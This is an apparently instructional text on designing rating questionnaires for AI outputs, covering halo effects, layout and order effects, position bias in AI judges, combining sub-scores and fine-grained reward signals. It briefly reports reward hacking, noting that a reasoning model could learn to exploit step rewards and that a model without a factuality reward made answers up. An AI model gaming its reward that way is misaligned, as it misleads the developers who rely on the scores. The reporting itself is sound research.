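In the halo effect, a general impression of something influences judgments of its separate qualities. To detect it, Hosking and colleagues replaced one output in some pairs with a decoy that the same model had written for a different prompt. A decoy is obviously irrelevant, but its facts should be as accurate as any other output's.

Raters noticed the decoys and scored them lower more than 97% of the time. They correctly didn't mark the decoys down for repetition or formatting. But they did report more factual errors and self-contradiction, even though they were told that correct but irrelevant information should pass on both criteria.

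Designers more often notice the halo effect when sub-scores correlate. For the dataset described in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), Nvidia had raters score each output on five qualities. Helpfulness correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence and only 0.06 with verbosity. In the older *HelpSteer* (2023) data, helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.85. The researchers explain the increase by saying that newer models nearly always write coherently, so correctness now decides how helpful an answer is. That is plausible, but the numbers would look the same if raters formed one impression and entered it for both qualities.

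A high correlation doesn't prove a halo effect, because good outputs tend to be good in several ways. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, makes this point about AI models that grade student essays. The study used a statistical model to predict each sub-score from the essay's quality, the judge's harshness and the difficulty of the criterion, then measured how the unexplained parts of the sub-scores correlated. Even this measure varied between analyses of the same human graders, ranging from 0.00 to 0.26 in one and from 0.36 to 0.59 in another.

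A designer can also test for a halo effect by having different people answer each item, though decoys are easier to interpret. Suppose correctness and helpfulness scores correlate at 0.9 when one rater gives both, but at 0.6 when two raters give one each. Some of that gap is ordinary disagreement between people, so the designer should also check how well two raters' helpfulness scores correlate. If they correlate at 0.8, disagreement probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and a halo effect is a likely cause of the rest.

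Asking about each item separately can reduce the problem. When Sunkavalli had six inexpensive AI judges score each criterion in a separate request, the median unexplained correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses a separate prompt and rubric for each of four qualities. Separation is harder with people because they remember the output from the previous item. The closest equivalent is to give each item to different raters, but then every rater has to read the output.

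### Which items to keep

Correlated items aren't necessarily redundant. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that five criteria for judging AI-written consulting work correlated at about 0.60 on average and probably measured only two or three underlying qualities. Each criterion still added something to the decision to accept or reject a piece of work. An accuracy item that agrees with the helpfulness item 95 times out of 100 may be worth keeping for the five cases where they differ.

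A question is a good candidate for removal if nearly every output scores well on it. Coherence scores in the HelpSteer2 data averaged 3.64 out of 4, and raters agreed much less about coherence than about helpfulness (a weighted kappa of 0.43 against 0.79), partly because the coherence scores varied so little. A tick box for the rare incoherent answer would collect most of the same information with less work.

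Asking raters more questions may not improve a reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that a model trained only on helpfulness scores reached 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on scores for all five qualities. But the raters had also scored the other four qualities, and thinking about correctness may have improved their helpfulness scores. The result therefore doesn't show that Nvidia could have asked only about helpfulness.

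Three or four specific items and one overall item are a sensible starting point for most projects. The designer can then drop any item whose answers never change a decision.

### How layout changes the answers

Even two questions can give different results depending on how they appear on the screen. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 raters in the United States to one of five layouts and had them label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone saw the same definitions and examples, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

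| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, with "neither" as an option | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

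Raters used both labels least when the two were on one screen. That layout is probably the most common, since it needs the fewest clicks. Kern and colleagues suggest that some raters may have settled for ticking one box and moved on, although the instructions let them tick both. Alternatively, seeing the labels together may have made raters think too hard about the difference between them. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

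When raters went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, they used the second label less often than raters who started with it. The researchers suspect fatigue. The order made much less difference when raters answered both questions about each tweet before moving to the next.

To see whether the layout affected trained models, the researchers trained a separate set of BERT classifiers (BERT is a small language model) on the labels from each layout. They tested the classifiers on 750 tweets with labels from all five layouts. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on tweets with and without the label) was 77.2% with the one-screen labels and between 79.2% and 80.2% with the others. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

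These differences are modest, but classifiers with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes. For offensive language, the predictions of the classifier trained on one-screen labels agreed less with those of the other classifiers (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than the others' predictions did with each other (0.86 to 0.90). Classifiers did no better when they were trained and tested on labels from the same layout. With labels from the layout in which hate speech came second for the whole batch, a classifier also needed more hate speech labels to perform acceptably.

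No layout was clearly best, partly because nobody knows the correct labels. Kern and colleagues recommend using several layouts, so that the data doesn't reflect the quirks of just one. A developer who does this should keep the mix constant between rounds. The raters labelled content rather than choosing between AI outputs, so the effects on preference data could be larger or smaller.

### When the first answer decides the second question

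The same group had found larger effects in an earlier experiment, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022). Kern and colleagues report that raters in that experiment labelled 41.3% of tweets as hate speech and 40.0% as offensive when both labels were on one screen. These figures were 46.6% and 35.4% when raters were asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% and 33.8% when they were asked about offensive language first.

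Offensive language had its lowest share when it came first, so coming first doesn't always get a category more labels. The slides *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022) show a likely reason, which is that the second question appeared only after certain answers to the first. A "yes" ended the questions about that tweet if hate speech came first, while a "no" ended them if offensive language came first.

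Raters who wanted to save effort therefore had a reason to say "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. Consistent with this, about 18% of tweets received neither label when the hate speech question came first, and 27% when the offensive language question did. It is impossible to tell how much of this difference came from the order and how much from the skipping rule. The same problem can arise if only raters who find a wrong date have to type in the correct one, because some will stop reporting wrong dates. A designer can avoid this by making every answer lead to the same number of questions.

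The order of the outputs also matters. The 2022 raters, who each labelled 20 tweets, called the moderately hateful ones hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, but only 33% of the time after seeing worse ones. Similarly, raters would probably score a mediocre tax answer higher after several terrible ones. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, recommend showing outputs in random order. It's best to draw a new order for each rater, because a shared order gives each output the same neighbours every time.

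### AI raters and the choice of design

Developers who use AI judges might hope to avoid these problems, since a model doesn't get bored or try to finish early. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested this on the same 3,000 tweets with seven models, including GPT-5.4, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. They varied three features of the task, which gave 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 designs:

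- The model labelled offensive language first and hate speech second in one request, did so in the opposite order, or labelled them in separate requests.
- Each request contained one tweet or six.
- The model gave only its labels, or also gave its confidence in each.

Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design. Labels from repeated runs of the same design were very consistent, with a median kappa of 0.91. The median kappa fell to 0.76 when the same model labelled the same tweets under different designs. Agreement with the majority of human raters was lower, at 0.54.

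Small design changes affected how many tweets the models labelled offensive. Putting six tweets in a request lowered the share by 5.9 percentage points on average, while asking for confidence raised it by 2.3 points. Across all combinations of model and design, the share labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

A developer who ran one design three times would see almost none of the variation between designs. Based only on the number of tweets, the margin of error for the share of offensive tweets would be 1.5 percentage points. Adding the variation between runs barely changes that margin, but adding the variation between designs raises it to 11.1 points, and adding the variation between models raises it to 12.8. With all of these included, the margin for hate speech is 17.7 points.

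The AI raters were also more sensitive to design than people. Without the designs that asked for confidence, which the human raters never saw, the AI raters' spread between designs was 1.4 times the human spread for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech. This comparison is approximate because the two sets of designs also differed in other ways.

The same change could have opposite effects on people and models, or on different models. Putting the hate speech and offensive language labels on one screen lowered people's rate of offensive labels by about 6 points, while asking the models for both together, with offensive language first, raised the models' rate by 2.7 points. Sending tweets in batches raised the hate speech rate for three models and lowered it for four. A designer therefore can't test a layout on an AI judge and assume that people, or even another model, will react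 the same way.

The study covers two debatable labels and leaves out Claude and Gemini models. Questions with clear answers may be less sensitive. The researchers also kept the definitions' wording constant, so their figures don't include the effects of rewording.

### Where to put the overall question

When raters answer both specific questions and an overall one, the order can affect their answers. Raters who give the overall score first may adjust their later answers to fit it. If they give it last, they may focus on the faults they were just asked about and forget the rest.

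Hosking and colleagues checked for this second effect, called priming. The raters who looked for errors also gave each output an overall score at the end. These scores correlated more strongly with almost every type of error than the scores from the group that only rated overall quality did. The researchers concluded that checking for errors had changed how raters judged quality.

They are probably right, but the check doesn't prove it. The same people reported the errors and gave the primed scores, so the two would have been more closely related even without priming. Someone who spots a wrong date will report it and also lower the score, while a rater in the other group may never have noticed it. A cleaner test would give two groups the same questions and change only the position of the overall question.

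The order of the questions may also affect which model scores higher. One group rated Falcon 40B just ahead of MPT 30B on average, by 3.79 to 3.76, while the other rated MPT ahead by 3.77 to 3.66. These differences could be due to chance, but developers often choose between models based on gaps of about this size.

For the tax assistant, the overall question should probably come last, because the developer wants raters to check the deadline before they decide how good the answer is. To learn what ordinary users would think, it's better to ask a separate group only the overall question.

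### Scoring each output before comparing them

A similar choice arises when raters both score and compare outputs, as Nvidia's did. Wang, Dong and colleagues report that, in their initial analysis, having the same rater score both responses in sequence led to better-calibrated scores and less careless work. They also cut the number of responses per prompt from four to two to reduce raters' mental load.

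Scoring first means that raters have checked each answer against the request before they start looking for differences between the two. It also leaves a record of pairs in which both answers were bad. The drawback is that raters may simply repeat their scores when they compare. For the tax assistant, the sequence might be:

1. Show the user's question and the first answer. Ask whether every date and amount is correct, then how far the user could get with her next step today.
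2. Hide the first answer, show the second, and ask the same questions.
3. Show both answers side by side, and ask which is better overall and by how much.

### Left, right, first and second

Raters may favour an answer because of where it appears, which is one possible reason the second response won more often in Nvidia's preference data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that the second response also had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for the first, but raters had read the responses in the same order when they scored them, so position could have affected the scores too.

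Randomising which answer appears on the left and which on the right stops position from favouring one model. Suppose 70% of raters truly prefer answer B to answer A, but one choice in ten goes to whichever answer is on the right. B wins 63% of the time if it's always on the left and 73% if it's always on the right. If the position is random, B wins 68% of the time. That still slightly understates the preference for B, but the error no longer depends on which model the developer put on the right. The instrument should record the positions for each choice so that the developer can measure their effect.

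AI judges have position effects too, often in favour of the first answer. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve AI judges, showing them each pair of answers in both orders. They chose the first answer both times in 15.0% of comparisons and the second both times in 4.2%. The bias was stronger when they judged relevance than when they judged naturalness. It also depends on the model. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily be chance.

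A developer can show an AI judge every pair of outputs in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. Human raters would remember the first round, so it's better to show the two orders to different people.

### Combining the sub-scores

Developers often need to combine ratings on several items into a single number. They usually take a weighted average, and the choice of weights can determine which answer scores higher. In this example, answer A is confident but gives the wrong deadline, while answer B is cautious and gives the right one.

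| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2 | 5 |
| Ease of reading | 5 | 3 |
| Clear next step | 5 | 3 |
| Average with equal weights | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Average with half the weight on accuracy | 3.5 | 4.0 |

A wins with equal weights, and B wins if accuracy counts for half. The winner changes when accuracy reaches 40% of the weight. Equal weights aren't neutral here, because ease of reading and a clear next step are closely related, and together they give something like "pleasant to use" two-thirds of the total.

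A developer could instead estimate the weights from raters' overall scores, as Hosking and colleagues did in their regression, but this underweights whatever the raters neglected. With the weights from that experiment, ignoring a length limit would lower the overall score more than twice as much as a factual error. It's better to choose the weights deliberately and keep the original sub-scores, so that someone can change the weights later.

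No set of weights works well for a fault that should disqualify an answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, argue that a model trained on a plain weighted sum can improve the easy qualities at the expense of factual accuracy. For the search assistant of the Chinese platform RedNote, they divided the criteria into two sets. One set contains requirements that every answer must meet, such as factual accuracy, and the other contains qualities that can be traded off, such as brevity. With every score between 0 and 1, the reward is:

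reward = gate × quality

Quality is a weighted average of the second set. The gate is a geometric mean of the m requirements in the first set, with a small constant δ added to prevent numerical problems when a score is 0:

gate = [(s₁ + δ)/(1 + δ) × … × (s_m + δ)/(1 + δ)]^(1/m)

Suppose there are two requirements and δ is 0.01. Answer A fails the deadline requirement and passes the other, so its gate is about 0.10, which reduces its perfect quality score of 1 to a reward of about 0.10. Answer B passes both, so its gate is 1 and its reward equals its quality score of 0.5, about five times A's reward.

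However, because the gate is an average, each requirement counts for less as the list gets longer. If there are ten requirements and A fails only the one about the deadline, its gate is 0.63, and A beats B by 0.63 to 0.5. If a wrong deadline should rule an answer out, a simpler and safer rule is to give a reward of zero to any answer that fails a requirement. User engagement improved slightly in RedNote's online test, but the test compared the whole system with the previous one, so it doesn't show how well the gate worked.

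## Asking about outcomes, visible behaviour or causes

A rule that gives zero to any answer with a wrong deadline works only if raters report the wrong deadline. To stop the assistant repeating the mistake, the developer also needs to know what caused it. Even after reading an answer closely, raters can see only some things about it, such as a wrong deadline, and have to guess at others, such as the cause of the mistake.

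### A ladder from result to repair

An outcome item is about the result for the person using the output, such as whether she could finish her task. A behaviour item is about something visible in the output, such as whether it contradicts an earlier statement. A diagnostic item is about why the output went wrong or what would fix it.

A designer can arrange such questions on a ladder of inference, where higher rungs usually require more guessing. The table illustrates six rungs using the tax answer that explains the rules correctly but gives the wrong deadline.

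| Rung | Possible rating | What the rater can observe | What the rater has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result for the user | "She would file too late" | The answer and the official deadline | What the user would do with the answer |
| Visible behaviour | "It gives a date without a source" | The whole behaviour | Almost nothing |
| Location of the fault | The sentence with the deadline | The text, and the official deadline | Where exactly the fault starts and ends |
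| Type of error | "Factual error, major" | The mismatch between the two dates | Which category fits best, and how serious it is |
| Cause inside the model | "It learned last year's date" | Nothing | The entire explanation |
| Suggested fix | "Change the date" or "Connect it to the tax office's calendar" | The correct date | Whether a change to the system would work |

Even questions about outcomes involve some guessing. A paid rater has to imagine what the user would do, and the user might notice the right date on the form. The earlier item about how far the user could get today limits this guessing.

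Raters have to guess least when a question asks about visible behaviour, such as whether an answer gives a source for a date. But that behaviour may not matter, because a date without a source can still be right. Locating a fault is harder, because raters have to look up the correct deadline, for example, before they can mark the one in the answer as wrong. They also have no sentence to mark when the fault is an omission, such as not mentioning a form the user needs.

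A list of error types can include causes without anyone noticing. If a response gives the wrong deadline, a rater can confirm a "factual error" by checking the official date, but "outdated information" is a guess about where the wrong date came from. The date could be last year's deadline, another country's, or made up.

The top rung combines two different requests, correcting the output and recommending a change to the system. A rater who knows the right date can correct the sentence without knowing why the model got it wrong. Recommending a change to the system is much harder because it depends on the cause.

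### What raters can know about causes

A model's answer results from calculations with billions of numbers, and sometimes from search results and instructions that raters never see. If the answer gives a wrong date, any of several processes could have caused the error. A rater who has to name the cause will probably choose the explanation that sounds most plausible.

People can be wrong about the causes of even their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people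 often explain their choices by relying on a general theory of what would be a sensible reason, rather than by observing their own thinking.

Raters are in a worse position than the shoppers because they are explaining a system that doesn't work the way they do. Agreement between raters doesn't help much either. If most of them have heard that AI models rely on old training data, they may blame that data for the wrong deadline, and the developer may retrain the model when the fault was in its search tool.

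But Nisbett and Wilson expected such explanations to be right when the real cause was both noticeable and plausible. Someone who has maintained a tax assistant for years may therefore be able to diagnose many of its faults, even without seeing inside the model.

### What a score doesn't explain

The best argument for diagnostic items is that a developer can't tell from a score what to repair. If raters report that the user "could start but would get stuck", the reason may be a wrong date, a missing form number or one unreadable sentence. Collecting more scores would make the developer more certain that something is wrong, but wouldn't identify which of these is the cause.

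*Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (Higgins, Widdows and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem at LivePerson, which provides customer service chatbots. If the people who maintained a bot had only a running quality score, they typically had to spend days or weeks reading transcripts, inventing their own categories of failure and working out fixes.

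Some measurements predict quality but don't show what to fix. Long conversations tend to be bad, for example, but their length is usually a consequence of the problem. A bot that took food orders had some long conversations because it ignored the customer's first message, which was relatively easy to fix, and others because the order was complicated, which was harder to fix.

This shows that developers need diagnoses, but not that raters should make them. A designer can try to compromise by asking raters for enough detail that someone else can find the cause.

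### ABC-Eval: counting behaviours in conversations

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, tested behaviour items directly against scores and comparisons. They had 46 students hold 400 conversations with four chatbots, 100 with each, averaging about 30 messages per conversation. Paid raters who hadn't taken part then judged the conversations in four ways:

- For ABC-Eval, the researchers' new method, they checked every chatbot message for 16 behaviours, such as contradicting itself or ignoring what the user just said, and answered yes or no for each.
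- They scored every chatbot message from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as consistency and relevance.
- They scored each whole conversation on the same eight qualities.
- They compared pairs of conversations on the same eight qualities.

A second rater judged 100 of the conversations so that the researchers could measure agreement. Krippendorff's alpha was higher for most of the behaviours than for most of the scores and comparisons.

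The students had also rated the quality of their own conversations, and the researchers tested how well each item predicted these ratings. For emotional understanding, relevance and consistency, behaviours generally predicted quality better than the matching scores did, and comparisons predicted it worst. Together, the behaviours also explained more of the variation in quality than any other method did.

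Mistakes about common sense were among the strongest predictors of quality, while factual accuracy predicted little. A developer shouldn't keep only the behaviours that predict user satisfaction, because that would remove the item about facts, and overall scores also tend to miss factual errors.

### Where scores did as well

For each item, Finch and colleagues also counted how many of the six pairs of chatbots differed significantly at the 5% level. They used the same number of conversations per chatbot for every method.

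| Quality | Behaviours, yes or no | Score per message | Score per conversation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Wrong fact: 6; correct use of a fact: 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Consistency | Contradicts itself: 5; repeats itself: 3; contradicts the user: 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Emotional understanding | Lacks empathy: 5; shows empathy: 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Relevance | Ignores the user: 2; off topic: 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

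Questions about behaviours worked best where the definition gave raters something specific to look for, such as a false statement. Scoring each message worked slightly better for relevance, possibly because relevance comes in degrees and a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a slight detour from a complete change of subject.

These counts don't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many pairs of chatbots truly differed in each quality. Measuring one quality through several behaviours also gives the method more chances to find a difference.

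Checking behaviours takes much longer than scoring a conversation. The median times per conversation were:

- 2.8 minutes to score the whole conversation
- 4.4 minutes to compare conversations
- 15.2 minutes to check the selected behaviours
- 19.9 minutes to score every message

The 15.2 minutes covers only the behaviours the researchers kept after seeing the results. Checking all 16 took 25.6 minutes, longer than scoring every message. The researchers estimated that judging all 400 conversations once would cost about $2,000 with the selected behaviours and $370 with whole-conversation scores. They recommended whole-conversation scores for measuring overall quality, with behaviour checks added to find particular strengths and weaknesses.

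### Unequal training

The raters didn't have the same preparation for each method. Before checking behaviours, they practised on three conversations written to cover difficult cases, and saw an explanation whenever they disagreed with the correct labels. They could continue only if they made very few mistakes on the third conversation. Finch and colleagues describe no such training or screening for the scores and comparisons. The higher agreement on behaviours may therefore come partly from practice, not just the type of question.

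The pilot tests suggest that removing weak raters did little by itself to raise agreement. Agreement was 0.43 among everyone who went through training and 0.45 among those who passed, although only a few people took part. The researchers didn't test how much the training helped. A fair comparison would also train raters in what a 2 or a 4 means for each quality.

Giving raters fewer, related labels at a time may have mattered more. Agreement was 0.18 in the first pilot, where raters watched for four to nine labels at once, and 0.49 in the second, where each task had at most four related labels. The second pilot also included more graduate students, but agreement among graduate students alone still rose from 0.39 to 0.50. A long list of behaviours is easier to use if raters go through it a few items at a time.

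The chatbots in this study are now very old. They made common-sense mistakes in 15–20% of their messages, so raters had many to find. In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2025) adapted the labels for newer chatbots and had experienced language professionals judge whole conversations. The raters agreed on over 89% of answers on average. Agreement was above 95% for factual errors and unsafe content, but could be as low as about 74% for repetition.

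These are raw percentages, which look high when faults are uncommon because raters often agree by chance. Mendonça and colleagues chose conversations to include a mix of faults, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. After interviewing several raters, they attributed the remaining disagreements to personal opinion.

### Labels that lead to fixes

LivePerson's system links behaviours to fixes. Three experienced customer service agents read just over 1,000 conversations, about half from four of the company's bots and the rest from a telephone service for bus information. For each turn, they chose one of nine labels, such as "Input Rejected" or "Ignored Consumer", and updated a running quality score from 1 to 5.

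The agents didn't have to recommend fixes. An expert at the company had made a table linking each label to possible repairs, and colleagues who maintained bots helped refine it. One possible repair for "Input Rejected" is to accept more forms of reply, and one for "Bad Transfer" is to check that the customer has reached a human. The designers split misunderstandings into three labels because each needed different repairs.

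The agents agreed fairly well on the labels, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.68. Most labels describe something visible in the conversation, so this doesn't show that the agents would have agreed on causes or fixes. For the quality score, a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses was only 0.52. The labels may be easier to apply consistently than the score, although the two statistics aren't directly comparable.

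The agents' experience in live customer service may explain some of this success. The study has no comparison group of ordinary raters, and Higgins and colleagues note that nobody had yet tested whether less experienced people would find the labels as easy to understand.

The researchers had expected some labels to always indicate a problem, but the same behaviour could be helpful or annoying depending on the context. Asking a customer to confirm that "next Wednesday" means a certain date can prevent a mistake, while asking her to confirm that she pressed 3 is irritating. Asking for confirmation once usually raised the quality score, but asking more than six times could lower it. The developer therefore needed the score to tell whether a fix was necessary and the label to tell which fixes to consider.

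One bot is an example of how the two work together. When its quality score dropped, 54% of the labels were "Provides Assistance". Despite its positive name, the label meant in this case that the bot was making unsuitable suggestions or transferring customers when it shouldn't.

The researchers estimated how much this information could narrow the search for a repair. Without it, maintainers had an average of 28.6 possible actions to consider at each turn. The quality score reduced this to 9.7, and the score and labels together reduced it to 5.4. The estimate assumes that a program could predict the score and labels perfectly, and that the right repair is always among those listed for the label. The researchers didn't test whether the recommended repairs improved the bots.

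### Marking the sentence that went wrong

When training a model, developers can also use the location of a fault in its output. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had raters mark two groups of errors in a model's answers to factual questions. One group covered irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent passages, and the other covered claims that were wrong or that the supplied sources didn't support. Raters also reported missing information, which they could mark in the sources but not in the answer.

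Raters rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed much more often on which part of the answer contained it. Two raters gave the same verdict on 83% of clauses judged for irrelevance and similar faults, 92% of sentences judged for factual accuracy, and 85% of whole answers judged for completeness. The researchers therefore trained three reward models, one each for clauses, sentences and whole answers.

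This gives the assistant a much more specific signal than a single score. For factual errors, it works roughly like this:

reward for a sentence = 0.5 × (+1 if the reward model predicts no error, −1 if it predicts one)

Suppose the tax answer has four sentences and only the last contains a false date. If the reward model classifies all four correctly, it scores them 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so training can discourage the last sentence specifically. An ordinary preference model would give the whole answer one score.

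Expertise is less of a problem in this comparison because the same 15 screened raters gave both the detailed feedback and the ordinary preferences. Each task took about six minutes per question, but raters judged only one answer for the detailed feedback and compared all six pairs from a set of four answers for the preferences. The equal times therefore don't mean that marking errors in an answer is as fast as comparing two answers.

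In a test on 200 questions, the model trained on detailed feedback made fewer errors of both types that raters marked than the model trained on preferences. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. But the test probably favoured this model, because raters judged the answers using the same kind of detailed questions that had produced its training data.

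When raters compared overall quality, they preferred the model trained on detailed feedback in 30.5% of cases (61 wins) and the other model in 24.5% (49 wins), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that detailed feedback reduces the faults that raters mark, but only weak evidence that people prefer the resulting answers.

Each type of feedback was also needed to balance the others. When the researchers left out the reward for relevance, the model copied long passages from its sources, and its answers became about 76% longer. Without the reward for factual accuracy, it gave short, direct answers and made many of them up. A developer who asks raters to mark only one type of fault may therefore make another worse.

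Wu and colleagues also asked raters to rewrite each answer without its errors. They used these corrected texts to work out which of the model's other answers left out more information, and trained the completeness model on the results. The corrections were useful even though nobody had asked the raters why the model left things out.

### Do raters need to name the type of error?

Machine translation offers a closer test of what recording the type of error adds. The leading method for detailed evaluation is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Raters mark each error, choose its category from a fixed list, and usually decide whether it is major or minor (*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, 2025).

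A newer method keeps each error's location and severity but drops its category. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), raters marked every error as major or minor, then scored the whole passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. They had a special tag for missing content, because an omission leaves nothing to mark in the translation.

The researchers tested both methods on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and a human, using an earlier MQM evaluation by a highly skilled team as the standard. The new method and a fresh round of MQM each ordered 74 of the 78 pairs of translators (94.9%) the same way as the standard. Direct scores without error marking did noticeably worse.

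Dropping the categories therefore didn't make the ranking less accurate in this test. But the MQM raters were professionals experienced with the method, while the others were bilingual speakers or translators, so the study can't separate the effect of the categories from the effect of expertise. The result is still encouraging for a developer on a budget, because the new method did as well without specialists, even though using an MQM evaluation as the standard probably favoured MQM.

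The number of errors found depended heavily on the raters. The skilled team marked 3.37 errors per passage, but the professionals who repeated the MQM evaluation marked only 0.53. The two teams for the new method marked 0.45 and 1.00. A developer who compares error counts from two teams could therefore conclude that one translation is worse when its raters were only stricter.

Turning marked errors into a score also causes problems. The usual MQM formula subtracts 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor error:

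score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

A passage with two major errors scores −10. A passage twice as long with the same error rate would score −20, although its quality would be no worse. When Kocmi and colleagues applied this formula to the errors from the new method, the resulting ranking matched the standard less well than the raters' own overall scores did. The best method in this experiment therefore had raters both describe the errors and give an overall score.

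Even skilled raters often disagree about the exact text to mark. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) measures the overlap between raters' marks with an F1 score, which is 1 for identical marks and 0 for no overlap. The score was at most 0.51, and was lower for minor errors than for major ones.

Having a second person revise the marks can help. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that separate teams agreed more closely after such revisions. The researchers also planted false marks on text that no rater had marked as wrong. Reviewers usually removed or changed these, but kept more of them than the researchers expected. A second rater may therefore accept some false marks just because they are already there.

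MQM's categories are still worth the extra work if someone will act on them. A company that can fix terminology errors by updating a glossary needs to know which errors involve terminology, but a company that only wants to choose between two translation systems probably doesn't need the categories.

### Steps and final answers in mathematics

Researchers once debated whether developers should reward a correct final answer in mathematics or have raters check each step. This choice resembles the one between "immediate outcomes" and "decision-making" in the delivery game.

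Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using primary-school problems. Both led to similar numbers of wrong final answers. But a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, such as two mistakes that cancel out. To get correct reasoning as well, the researchers needed labels for the steps or a reward model whose judgments resembled such labels. Their best system had faulty reasoning in 3.4% of the solutions with correct final answers, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system.

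Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder competition problems. Raters labelled each step as correct, incorrect or unclear, and stopped at the first mistake. The researchers used about 800,000 of these labels to train a reward model to choose the best of many solutions to each problem. It chose a correct one 78.2% of the time, against 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two models learned from different sets of solutions, but step labels also produced better results in smaller experiments with matched data.

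These raters checked whether each line on the page was correct, so step labels are behaviour items. Finding the first false line doesn't show what caused it, because the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Later work made human step labels less important in mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the raters with a program that had a model finish the solution several times from each step and checked how often it reached the right answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a strong reasoning model trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Its developers had also tried rewarding steps, but steps were hard to define and to judge reliably, and the model could learn to exploit the reward.

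Step labels are most useful when bad work can still produce a correct result and no program can check the work, so their early advantage is not a reason to ask for them everywhere. The tax assistant, for example, could add up the wrong expenses and get the right refund by luck, so a rater should check the expenses.

### Reasons under a thumbs-down button

Some chat products show a short menu of reasons when a user presses thumbs-down. The menu takes little effort to use and separates complaints that a plain thumbs-down would combine. But such menus easily mix different kinds of judgment. "Didn't follow my instructions" describes behaviour, "factually wrong" is a type of error, and "out of date" or "lazy" is a theory about the cause.

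A menu also changes who responds, because some users will avoid the thumbs-down if it leads to another question and the thumbs-up doesn't. Raters in the hate speech experiment may have similarly chosen answers that let them skip a question. Other users will choose the first reason that seems close enough. Developers can reduce these problems by recording the thumbs-down before the menu appears, letting users choose several reasons or none, and randomising the order of the reasons. The choices can suggest what to investigate, but they don't show how common each fault is, because they come only from users who answered.

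Many users offer no explanation. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained feedback, often as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 people to find out why. One said "explaining why" a response was wrong was hard, and others knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words. Many just repeated their request, started a new chat or did the task themselves.

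The researchers then built a chat interface with several aids for giving feedback. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare versions side by side, or open a panel with clarifying questions from the model. Twenty people did one writing task with this interface and another with ordinary ChatGPT. The researchers judged each piece of feedback on whether it referred to the user's goal, was specific enough to act on, and was clear.

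| Measure | ChatGPT | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32.5% | 58.4% |
| Feedback specific enough to act on | 65.9% | 90.6% |
| Clear feedback | 77.6% | 84.9% |
| Average length in characters | 242 | 585 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one for clarity. Participants said they could comment on a specific place without copying text or explaining everything. That supports asking people to point at a fault, although the study can't show which of the aids caused the differences and didn't test a menu of reasons.

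The extra detail had a drawback. Nine of the 20 participants felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them, and their ratings of the finished text were about the same for both interfaces. Sharma and colleagues measured whether the feedback was specific enough to act on, but not whether acting on it produced better text. Participants were also mostly explaining changes they wanted in their own documents, which they knew much more about than how the model works.

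### Dividing the work between raters and analysts

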